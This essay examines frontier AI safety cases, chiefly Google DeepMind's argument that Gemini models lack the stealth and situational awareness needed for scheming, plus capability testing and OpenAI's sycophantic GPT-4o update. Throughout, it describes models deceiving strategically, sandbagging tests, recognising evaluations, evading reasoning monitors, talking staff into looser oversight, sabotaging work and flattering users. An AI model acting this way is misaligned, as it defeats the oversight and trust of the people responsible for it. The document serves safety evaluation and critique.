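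3. *The model lacks the stealth.* It did worse than people on tasks that stand in for real scheming.
4. *The model lacks the awareness.* It failed most of a second set of tasks, and a model that fails them does not have even basic awareness.
5. *Conclusion.* The model could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

The stealth tests require a software agent to pursue a forbidden aim without raising suspicion, and the awareness tests require it to notice something about its own set-up and act on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two of the five stealth challenges and two of the eleven awareness challenges, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model.

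The logic is sound. Either premises 1 and 4 or premises 2 and 3 are enough for the conclusion, so Google DeepMind needs only one of the two abilities to be both necessary and missing.

Barrett and colleagues doubt that either is necessary. A stealthy model with no awareness could cause harm if somebody gave it the information it would otherwise have had to work out. An aware model with no stealth could talk employees into relaxing their oversight. If either ability is enough for harm, the company has to show that both are missing, which is harder. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the model really has each ability despite its test results, and that the two chances are independent:

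harm needs both abilities: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

harm needs only one: 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19

The numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on the word "both". Google DeepMind tested for both abilities, so it could switch to the more demanding version of the argument without new tests. The two sets of test results are probably not independent, though, because a model that deliberately did badly would fail both.

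### The outside review

The six reviewers came from Arcadia Impact, City St George's in London, and SaferAI, which gave the low scores to companies' safety frameworks. Each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, and together they spent roughly four person-months. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified the top claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the bias of people who write a safety case for their own product.

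Barrett and colleagues still commend the clear structure, the thoughtful tests and the decision to publish them, and say that most public justifications for releasing a frontier model are less explicit. That openness also gave the reviewers more to object to. Phuong and colleagues had listed many *defeaters*, doubts that would undermine the argument if true. For example, they accepted that an AI may act faster than its overseers can follow, that a company may save money by overseeing an AI less closely than it oversees its staff, and that they had compared the model with very few people.

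The reviewers could not tell whether the case had helped to justify deploying Gemini 2.5 Pro or was only research. There is some evidence that it was only research, because the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* described its capability thresholds for misalignment as "intended for illustration only". The reviewers nevertheless applied the standards for a deployment decision, so in some of their criticisms they expected more than a research paper would normally provide.

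Other gaps matter whatever the purpose was:

- *Severe harm.* Phuong and colleagues did not define it. In other work, Google DeepMind said that society should decide which harms are severe. The reviewers had to choose their own threshold, which was a single incident with losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties.
- *The system.* The case does not specify whether the claim covers only the language model or also its tools, memory and guardrails. The reviewers sketched a deployed system with eleven components and concluded that the tests examined one of them, the language model.
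- *The setting.* The claim concerns "internal deployment", which could mean Google DeepMind alone or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search, Chrome and Android.
- *The period.* The case also covers immediate successors within four months. During those months, the company would be trying to make its models better at planning and at understanding their surroundings, because customers want that. The same improvements could restore the missing link.

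The remark about eleven components is slightly too harsh. When Google DeepMind later ran the same tests on Gemini 3 Pro, it gave the model extra software to help it reflect and plan, though this setup is still far from a full deployment.

The reviewers also carried out their own pathway analysis. Phuong and colleagues had considered three threats, in which a model sabotages software, research or people's decisions. Barrett and colleagues worked through four broader pathways and asked what each would require of the model:

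| Pathway | Does it need awareness or stealth? |
|---|---|
| A misaligned model weakens safety systems during its routine work, and a later model exploits the gaps | Probably awareness, but not necessarily stealth, because people cannot check everything it produces |
| Staff hand over more and more work until they no longer understand their own systems | Neither |
| A misaligned model causes severe harm directly | Some of both, but its surroundings can supply part of each |
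| An employee gives a model too much access by mistake | Neither, though both would make the harm easier |

One of their scenarios for the last row is quite ordinary. An engineer lets a coding agent change the settings of an important service. The agent makes a change that passes the automatic checks, and a colleague approves it without noticing that it makes an outage more likely. The service then collapses under normal traffic, and airlines and payment companies that depend on it stop working.

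These pathways came from group brainstorming, and the reviewers relied on judgement to rate their plausibility. This is a limited weakness, because one credible pathway that bypasses an ability is enough to refute the claim that harm always requires it. But the coding agent scenario involves a mistake rather than misaligned aims, so whether it counts against Google DeepMind depends on exactly what the company claimed.

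### Two disasters without stealth

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems around the world. Barrett and colleagues cite an estimate of $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. That is less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so CrowdStrike is a much better example.

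In both disasters, a company made one bad change to an important system, and its ordinary checks failed to stop it. Nobody had to hide anything. This counts against premise 2, which depends on the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Phuong and colleagues describe the support for that claim in their diagram as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI with employees.

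Google DeepMind could reasonably reply that both disasters were accidents, while the safety case is about a model that acts deliberately. Oversight could be bad at catching honest mistakes and still good at catching saboteurs, since a saboteur may have to prepare for weeks and behave oddly along the way. The CrowdStrike disaster shows that checks can miss an error, but it is weak evidence about whether colleagues would miss deliberate sabotage.

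How much this reply helps depends on which of two claims the company is defending. The top claim in the diagram is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", and it does not mention scheming. The reviewers had asked about this beforehand and understood that the breadth was intentional. Oversight was supposed to prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. The two disasters are fair counterexamples and refute this broad claim, because a misaligned model can also make mistakes, and a bad update does the same damage whatever its author wanted.

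The text around the diagram mostly makes a narrower claim about severe harm *via scheming*. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) likewise says that a model needs both abilities to cause severe harm through the three kinds of sabotage. Accidents are not counterexamples to this narrower claim. But scheming means acting covertly, so a scheming model needs some stealth almost by definition. The substantive claim in premise 2 is that the level required is "top human-level".

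CrowdStrike was an accident, but it still gives a reason to question the level. If a single accepted change can do that much damage, a saboteur may need only one change that looks like an honest mistake. That takes some stealth, but perhaps no more than many competent engineers have. An AI could also make far more changes than any engineer, so it might eventually succeed even if reviewers caught most of them, provided the ones they caught also looked like honest mistakes.

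The reviewers briefly mention a third case, the French bank Société Générale, which may be the most useful because the concealment was deliberate. A trader there hid enormous unauthorised bets from his managers. It is hard to say whether he had "top human-level" stealth, because Phuong and colleagues did not define the term precisely.

Premise 1 has a similar problem. To show that awareness is necessary, Phuong and colleagues cite a 2022 report by Cotra and a 2024 paper by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann. According to Barrett and colleagues, both support the idea that deliberate scheming requires some awareness, but neither establishes how much. Ngo and colleagues also describe failures that require no awareness, such as *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is scored during training.

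The argument still supports a fairly modest conclusion, that a model probably needs some stealth and some awareness to cause severe harm through hidden, deliberate sabotage. Nobody has established how much of either it needs. A model with too little of both could still cause severe harm by mistake, or because someone gave it access it should not have had.

### How strongly the tests support the argument

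Even if both abilities were necessary, Google DeepMind would still have to show that the model lacks at least one. For each claim about this, two of the reviewers asked whether the test results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They graded the support on a five-point scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth that real scheming requires | Moderate |
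| Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse than people on the stealth tests | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic awareness | Weak |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro fails the awareness tests | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks sufficient awareness | Weak |

Support was moderate for the claims about how the model did in the tests, and weak for the claims about what it could do once deployed. An invented example shows how a failed test can mean so little. Suppose a model without real stealth fails the tests 90 per cent of the time. A model that has it still fails 60 per cent of the time, perhaps because the tests are unlike the work it is good at. Failure is then only 1.5 times as likely for the model without stealth. Someone who began at even odds should end up just 60 per cent confident that the stealth is missing:

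0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6

The reviewers gave low grades partly because nine of the eleven awareness tests check much the same thing, whether the model notices that its own settings are stopping it from finishing a task. They therefore count the eleven as about three distinct tests. They also objected that most of the tests last a single session, so they miss any awareness that a model builds up through memory over many sessions.

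The reviewers thought that two of the five stealth tests gave useful support to Google DeepMind's claim and two counted slightly against it. In one of the latter two, models swayed people's decisions between 35 and 56 per cent of the time without being detected. This may reflect persuasiveness more than stealth, but a company worried about sabotaged decisions should care about the result either way.

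The grades are informed opinion, and the reviewers declined to publish numerical estimates because the inputs were too subjective and the tests overlapped. They said the exercise sharpened their thinking but its outputs "were not directly useful". The gap between the two groups of claims is more reliable than any single grade because it follows from the difference between a few test tasks and everything a deployed system might do.

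### The argument in use

By November 2025, Google DeepMind was using the argument to judge a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, which solved one of four stealth challenges and three of eleven awareness challenges. Outside testers had found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google DeepMind accepted that this could affect users, but judged severe harm "very unlikely" because the model lacked sufficient stealth and awareness.

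The company still called this approach exploratory and tied no formal criteria for acceptable risk to it. But it cited the missing abilities as its reason for thinking that the model's observed tendency to deceive would not lead to severe harm. Outside testers gave that judgement some further support, finding that the model was unlikely to be able to cause a catastrophe on its own by sabotaging AI research. Still, the company was now deciding how seriously to take that tendency partly on the basis of an argument whose key claims about deployment had weak support.

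Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies the same reasoning more generally. It identifies the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm and sets each critical capability level at the minimum a model would need to follow them. If a model reaches none of these levels, the company considers its risk acceptable because "it should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to the harm.

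That conclusion holds at most for the paths the company has foreseen, since a path outside the threat model may not need the same capabilities.

The 2026 framework is more cautious in one respect, because it has a lower, "tracked" level for stealth and awareness, which it links to significant harm instead of severe harm. Stealth at this level means the ability to get around "basic oversight mechanisms", which seems easier to reach than top human-level stealth. Google DeepMind says it will periodically assess the remaining risk once a model reaches this level, including the risk from the company's own high-risk internal uses.

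### Starting from too few hazards

Some safety engineers think the problems with safety cases for frontier AI begin before anyone tests a model. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) explains that engineers of safety-critical systems commonly list the hazards and risk pathways first, then argue that the measures against each hazard are sufficient. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) complain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that people who write about safety cases for frontier AI have adopted the term without enough of the method. These writers concentrate their hazard analysis on a few catastrophic capabilities and behaviours, such as help with biological weapons or a model that deceives its developer.

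Definitions also narrow the range of hazards considered. An influential 2024 paper by Clymer and colleagues covers only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal, which could cause harm on any scale, becomes a hazard only when someone can foresee billions in damage. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, could cause psychological harm far below that threshold.

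They also object to the focus on the moment of release. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds into it are only part of the evidence. Much of the writing on frontier safety cases instead concludes that a finished model is safe because testers found no dangerous behaviour. Phuong and colleagues' case also relies almost entirely on tests of a trained model.

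AI researchers often justify safety cases by pointing out that nuclear power and aviation have used them for years. Feakins and colleagues observe that this record is a reason to use them for AI only if AI safety cases also use the methods behind it.

A narrow safety case is defensible because engineers often write separate cases for the parts of a system and combine them into one for the whole. Google DeepMind's argument could be a useful component on scheming if other components covered mistakes, misuse, and the harm that several AI agents might cause together. Barrett and colleagues could not establish whether it was part of a larger case, but they found that the company's framework left out some of these risks, including the combination of human misuse with a misaligned model.

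Feakins and colleagues do not supply the longer list. Their worked example covers two hazards, deceptive models and CBRN capabilities, under the goal of avoiding "catastrophic impact". They chose these to illustrate a method and say there are many others, but they do not say who should decide what else belongs on the list. Anyone who copied the example unchanged would start from much the same hazards as the people Feakins and colleagues criticise.

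## What tests can show about a missing capability

An inability argument usually relies on failed tests as evidence that a model cannot do something. A failed test shows that one version of a model did not complete certain tasks with the tools and number of attempts the tester allowed. From that result, the assessor has to infer a claim about everything people might do with the model after its release. Some kinds of test support that inference better than others.

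### Three kinds of assessment

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how frontier AI developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. The Forum is an industry body, and the practices are mainly those of its members. The developers use three main types of assessment.

A *relative capability assessment* compares a new model with an earlier one. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology tests than a model the developer already judged safe without safeguards, the developer can conclude that the new one is safe too. The earlier judgement can also apply to a model with similar scores, as long as it gets the same safeguards. These tests are mostly automatic and take a few days. The conclusion depends on the earlier judgement being right, and the comparison can miss a new kind of ability. A model that scores below its predecessors on general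 tests might still be more useful in a laboratory because it can interpret images.

A *bottleneck assessment* tests whether a model can get people past one step that experts believe stops most attackers. If it cannot, the developer concludes that the barrier is still there. Developers often compare novices using the model with human experts, and if the novices do far worse on the key technical tasks, they take this as evidence that the bottleneck remains. However, the chosen step may be the wrong one, and a model that fails at it could help attackers in some other way. Testers also usually examine one model at a time, so they can miss what attackers could do by combining two models with complementary strengths.

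In a *threat simulation assessment*, people or models work through a large part of the scenario with harmless stand-ins. For example, one group of novices might attempt a series of laboratory tasks with the model and another group without it. Because the simulation covers many steps, the developer doesn't have to assume which one is the bottleneck. If the group with the model does no better, the model does not seem to help similar people with similar tasks. Because simulations are expensive, the Frontier Model Forum suggests running them periodically to measure the general level of risk, rather than for every model.

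The shop could use all three on a smaller question. Suppose the woman who moved away has also changed her surname. The man knows only her first name, Anna, and that she recently bought a blue kettle. To find her, the agent would have to search for every Anna and work out which one he means. The assessor hopes to rule out this hazard on the grounds that the model isn't good enough at that kind of search.

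| Assessment | What the assessor does | Result | What she can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | Compares the model with last year's on general tests of search and reasoning | It scores lower | It is probably no better at finding Anna than last year's model, which helps only if last year's could not find her |
| Bottleneck | Gives the model 400 records and asks it to pick out the right Anna | It picks the wrong one | The man cannot rely on the model for this step, though he could do the step himself |
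| Simulation | Asks volunteers to find invented customers through the agent | Nobody succeeds | People who try as hard as the volunteers did seldom succeed |

Developers often screen models with the quicker comparison first. Only models that come near a threshold, or improve by more than a preset amount, go on to the slower tests. Like assessors of polluted land, developers may deliberately send more models than necessary to the slower tests, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

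### Why a failed test may not show inability

A model may fail a test it could have passed because the tester did too little *elicitation*, the effort to bring out everything a model can do. The right amount depends on who might misuse the model. A tester who is worried about a well-funded group should try the methods such a group could afford, including further training.

A model that refuses to answer gets the same score as one that doesn't know, so developers keep versions with reduced safety training for use in tests. If the shop's model declined to look for Anna in half of the trials, the assessor can learn something about its propensities from those trials, but not about its ability.

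Testers can also fix failures that have little to do with the model. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, describes trying different supporting software on a small, separate set of tasks and fixing spurious failures before the main test. After the test, it checks whether the limit on how much text the model could use was high enough, because a model that hit the limit partway through a task could look incapable.

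A model may fail a bottleneck test without internet access but pass it with access. The result also depends on the number of attempts. Suppose the agent finds Anna once in every hundred attempts on average. An assessor who tries twenty times has about an 82 per cent chance of seeing no success (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). If people then make a thousand such requests, the agent will succeed about ten times.

Twenty failures in a row are evidence that a system lacks a capability, but weaker evidence than they seem. If the attempts are independent, the system's true success rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. An assessor needs about 300 consecutive failures to lower that limit to 1 per cent.

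In practice, repeated attempts at a task are not fully independent, because some failures have a fixed cause. METR gives the example of an agent built on GPT-5 that was tested on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, it would solve about half of all the tasks with one attempt at each and about two-thirds with ten. Further attempts would add almost nothing. An assessor would therefore learn more from 300 different test cases than from running the same one 300 times.

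### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it can tell it is being tested. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on its own initiative, did not yet appear to be a significant risk. Since then, models have become better at recognising tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's own safety report, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. He adds that GPT-6 Astra already recognised many tests, sometimes without mentioning it. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, he reports that Google's model of that name was also much more aware of tests than earlier Gemini models, but he found mixed evidence on how much this affected the results.

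If a model recognises that it is being tested, this undermines conclusions about its propensities more than conclusions about its capabilities. In a test of propensity, the model may behave well because it has noticed that it is being watched, and the result is then weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. In a test of capability, recognition need not lower the model's score, just as students usually try harder when they know they are sitting an exam. It matters only if the model also holds back.

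Sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test, is hard to detect when it is slight. Any tester would be suspicious of a model that writes excellent software but fails a beginner's question on security. But GPT-6.2 Astra did only slightly worse than its predecessor on some of OpenAI's biological tests, and a small drop could be noise, a real loss of ability or sandbagging. Mowshowitz worries that it may be sandbagging but doesn't claim to have shown it. Testers can look for signs of sandbagging in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but this has become less reliable, because in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

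### When the tasks run out

METR measures how long a skilled person takes to complete each of its test tasks, most of which involve software. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The time at which the predicted chance is 50 per cent is the model's *50 per cent time horizon*. A two-hour horizon means the model is predicted to have even odds of completing a task that takes a person two hours, not that the model can work for two hours.

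In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with the notice "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." The suite has few tasks that long. Of the 228 tasks METR (2026) counted in January, 31 took eight hours or more. The task lengths are also uncertain. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting errors in them could lower the horizons of the most capable models by about 30 per cent, but it could not rule out any reduction from 0 to 60 per cent.

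The lack of an upper limit is the more serious problem when a developer wants to rule out a capability. To show that a model cannot carry out a cyberattack that would take a skilled person a month, for example, the developer needs to test it on tasks of roughly that length and see it fail. If the model does well on the longest tasks in the suite, the developer learns only that the model's horizon is at least as long as those tasks.

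A success rate below 50 per cent also doesn't show that a model is unable to do a task. If the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles, a model with even odds at 16 hours would succeed on one in three 32-hour tasks and one in five 64-hour tasks. A one-in-five chance may be enough for an attacker who can try several times.

An assessor also cannot assume that a model's time horizon in one field applies to another. METR (2026) found that horizons for operating a computer visually were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. A developer that ruled out a hazard because the model performed poorly at using a screen would have to reconsider as soon as someone gave the model a way to do the same work through code.

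### A randomised trial with 153 novices

In biology, more than in any other field, developers have relied on the gap between answering questions and carrying out tasks. They argue that even if a model knows a great deal about viruses, a novice still has to do the work by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a threat simulation.

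The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five laboratory tasks without human guidance. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence that stood in for making a virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The models ran without the extra filters that normally block dangerous exchanges, so the trial measured what the models could contribute, not how well the safeguards worked. The Frontier Model Forum helped to fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design.

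In the group with language models, 4 of 77 people completed the core sequence, or 5.2 per cent. In the other group it was 5 of 76, or 6.6 per cent. The ratio between the two rates is 0.79, so on the face of it the models made people slightly less successful. But only nine people finished, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Taking 6.6 per cent as the rate without a model, that interval has the following consequences:

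| Possible effect of the models | Completion rate with a model | Does the interval exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| Success halves | 3.3% | No |
| No effect | 6.6% | No |
| Success doubles | 13.2% | No |
| Success rises by the factor that forecasters expected | 14.8% | No |
| Success triples | 19.7% | Yes |

The fourth row comes from a companion study, in which experts and experienced forecasters predicted completion rates of 12 per cent without models and 27 per cent with them. They greatly overestimated completion in both groups, but their predicted ratio of 2.25 lies inside the interval. The trial therefore showed that the tasks were much harder than the forecasters believed, but it did not refute their view of how much the models would help.

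Hong and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They had planned for completion rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the low rates they observed, a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. The estimated increase in success on a "typical" task was 1.42-fold, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence.) On this analysis, there is about an 85 per cent probability that the AI models help at all, and an increase much above 2.6-fold is unlikely. The researchers chose the pooled analysis after the trial, so it carries less weight than the planned comparison, but other versions of the statistical model produced similar estimates.

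The intermediate steps also suggest some benefit. The people with language models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and on one task they succeeded about six days sooner. Someone with more than eight weeks might turn that lead into a finished result.

Models from mid-2025 probably did not triple novices' success, but they probably gave novices a modest benefit, so it would be wrong to conclude that language models do not help novices. The trial could not show whether a modest benefit is tolerable, and Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how much help should count as meaningful.

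The set-up could have biased the results in either direction. Participants had a fully equipped and stocked laboratory, which a real attacker would have to obtain. But they could work only during the sessions and had four hours of training in how to use the models. Some barely used the models, and 40 per cent never uploaded an image. Weak elicitation may explain part of the result, but in the one task with enough successes to check, heavier users did no better than light ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

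### Why the trial has aged

Participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. Developers have since released several generations of more capable models.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives some idea of current capability in virology. SecureBio, an outside organisation that assesses biological risks, tested the model on practical virology questions for which the expert baseline is 21.6 per cent. A version without the biological filters scored about 61 per cent. SecureBio counted only the questions that the model answered, so the score reflects the model's knowledge rather than the help an ordinary user could get from it.

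That score doesn't prove that a repeat of the trial would find a larger effect. The benefit in the laboratory was modest even though models already outperformed experts on biology tests in 2025. But the old upper limit of about 2.6 may not hold for the new models. They might make fewer of the errors that held participants back, and people have had another year to learn how to use AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case for frontier models. A developer that cited the trial today to rule out help for novices would be relying on evidence about models it has since replaced.

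### When a developer can no longer rule a hazard out

Tests often fail to show whether a model has a capability. OpenAI faced this problem in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can take actions with software tools. The company treated it as "High" in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level, and described the decision as a precaution. According to Fortune (2025), the resulting safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and flagging others for expert review. The next month, OpenAI made the same decision about GPT-5 and described it in almost the same words.

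OpenAI added safeguards because it could not prove that the model was safe, rather than waiting for proof that it was dangerous. The trial by Hong and colleagues, which used models from the same summer, does not establish that the precaution was unnecessary, because its results are compatible with a doubling of success. OpenAI also had to decide seven months before those results appeared. If the rating was a mistake, some biologists met needless refusals, which seems acceptable given that nobody yet knew whether the model was dangerous.

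A year later the same thing happened with computer security. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and advice from experts. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave the preliminary evidence on Astra as one reason to strengthen safeguards during training as well as before release.

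By 1 September, OpenAI had gathered more evidence and concluded that Astra met the threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level. The confirmation came 25 days after OpenAI found that it could no longer rule the capability out. If OpenAI had waited for proof before strengthening its safeguards, the model would have been under weaker protection for most of August. One case cannot show how often a capability that cannot be ruled out is later confirmed, but this one shows that confirmation can come within weeks.

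OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. As Mowshowitz quotes it, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biology. That statement includes no reservation about definitive evidence. Astra was also the first model OpenAI released to the public at the High level for AI self-improvement. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach that level.

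### Keeping a narrower rule-out

A company that stops ruling out one dangerous capability often still rules out a more advanced one. OpenAI no longer claims that its models are below High in biology, but it still places them below Critical. Anthropic similarly distinguishes help with making known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) from help with making new ones (CB-2). Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2.

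The reasoning combines two of the Frontier Model Forum's methods, relative assessment and bottleneck assessment. In the relative assessment, Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. In the bottleneck assessment, Opus 5.5 had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1, which limit how far it can replace scarce human experts. If Anthropic misjudged how much those weaknesses matter, the error would affect its conclusions about both models.

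The next model tested the same rule-out again. According to Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic had people work through demanding scientific exercises with Claude Mythos 5.2 and asked graders to judge the reports. Some results moved towards the threshold:

- The graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.
- In one exercise 13 of 16 participants, and in another 14 of 16, thought they could not have finished within the allotted 16 hours without it.

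Other results did not. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached CB-2.

Mowshowitz agrees with that decision, but he wants to know what score would have led to a different one. This is a strong objection, because a company that waits to see the results before deciding which of them matter can almost always find a weakness that justifies keeping the rule-out. However, the Frontier Model Forum points out that testers often discover flaws in a new test only while running it, so a threshold fixed in advance may turn out to be a bad one. A company could still publish a provisional threshold and explain any change.

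When the measurement is rough, even a published numerical limit does not settle whether a model has reached it. In the card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic also reported that its internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of its development work. According to Mowshowitz, a few days before the card for Mythos 5.2, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially as much as 3. He argues that, given this estimate, Anthropic could not confidently place the new model below its threshold for AI research. The estimate concerned a related internal model, so it does not apply exactly to Mythos 5.2. But if the limit is 2, an estimate of 1.9 that could be as high as 3 does not show whether the model is below it, and OpenAI's practice with Astra would be to treat the limit as reached.

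### How long a rule-out should last

The Frontier Model Forum offers two ways to allow for progress after a test. A developer can leave a buffer between the model's score and the threshold, or treat the result as valid only for a limited time. The size of the buffer affects how long the result can stay valid. Suppose the threshold is 60 points and the model scores 45. If better prompts and tools add three points a month, the buffer will last five months. If the model had scored 57, it would last one month, which leaves little time to test again and prepare safeguards. The rate of improvement is hard to predict, so a careful developer would set the result to expire well before the buffer is expected to run out.

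The capabilities people can get out of a model often grow quickly just after its release, when thousands of users start to experiment. This is a reason to schedule the first review within weeks. For comparison, Google DeepMind meant its inability argument to cover successors for up to four months. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eleven weeks after placing the first Astra at the Critical level, so even a quarterly review could have missed a model.

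SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and to updated versions on 6 November. It delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. A schedule like that leaves time to fix a problem found early, but hardly any to fix one found on the last day.

A date alone is not enough, because some events should end a rule-out immediately:

| Event | Why the old result may no longer hold |
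|---|---|
| The developer changes or retrains the model | The failed tests describe a different model |
| Someone connects a new tool | The model may now pass a test it used to fail |
| Users discover a better technique | The original elicitation was too weak |
| The developer gives more people access | More attempts mean more successes |
| Another company releases a complementary model | An attacker can use the two together |

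Wider access can come quickly. In November 2026, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* reported that OpenAI had started selling models to the public with cyber capabilities comparable to those it had restricted to vetted security teams two weeks earlier. OpenAI applied safeguards to the public models, so buyers may not get everything the vetted teams had. Still, a bank that had ruled out certain attacks because criminals could not obtain such a model would have had to reopen its assessment, even though nothing at the bank had changed.

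The period a rule-out covers should also depend on whether the developer can undo the release. A company that runs a model on its own computers can restrict it when a new test gives a worrying result. This works best for harms that build up gradually, because a sudden disaster leaves no time to react. Once people have downloaded the model, the company cannot take the copies back, and the rule-out has to hold for as long as anyone uses them.

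The shop has less control over these dates than a developer does. Its assessor may have tested the agent on 300 invented Annas and recorded 300 failures. If the supplier then replaces the model with a better one overnight, those failures came from a model the shop no longer uses. The assessor can ask the supplier for notice of every change and repeat the test each time, but that is a lot of work for a company with four employees.

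## Harms that arrived through channels nobody had listed

The shop's 300 failed searches concern a hazard that its assessor had already thought of. Other harms start somewhere that no test looked. When one occurs, investigators can go back to the assessment and work out why it did not help. There are three broad explanations, and the shop could run into any of them:

- *Unlisted.* Nobody at the shop thought of the customer who asks about bleach.
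- *False containment.* The shop ruled out the thief who wants a refund to his own bank account, but its new payment company can pay him.
- *Accepted.* The shop knew that the agent would pay some false claims below £100, and decided that checking every claim would cost more.

Each explanation calls for a different fix. If reviewers didn't list the hazard, they need to search more widely. If they wrongly believed a barrier would contain it, they need to test the barrier harder. If they accepted the hazard, they need to reassess how bad it could be.

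An entry as vague as "the model misbehaves" covers every possible incident, so a company that wrote it down could claim after any incident to have listed the hazard. It is more useful to count a hazard as listed only if the assessment specified an action to address it, such as a test to run or a control to maintain.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model that ran ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at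 the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's review raises concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour, but it describes no particular injury. It is therefore better evidence of a gap in the assessment than of how much harm followed. The update had gone through OpenAI's usual checks:

| Check | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
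| Safety tests | Mostly harm that a malicious user could do, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the launch |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | The users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Whether the model felt right in use | Some testers thought its behaviour slightly off |
| Sycophancy test for new versions | – | Did not exist |

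The expert testers came closest to finding the problem. Some worried about a change in tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and they had only an impression to weigh against good metrics. OpenAI launched the update because users in the trial had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

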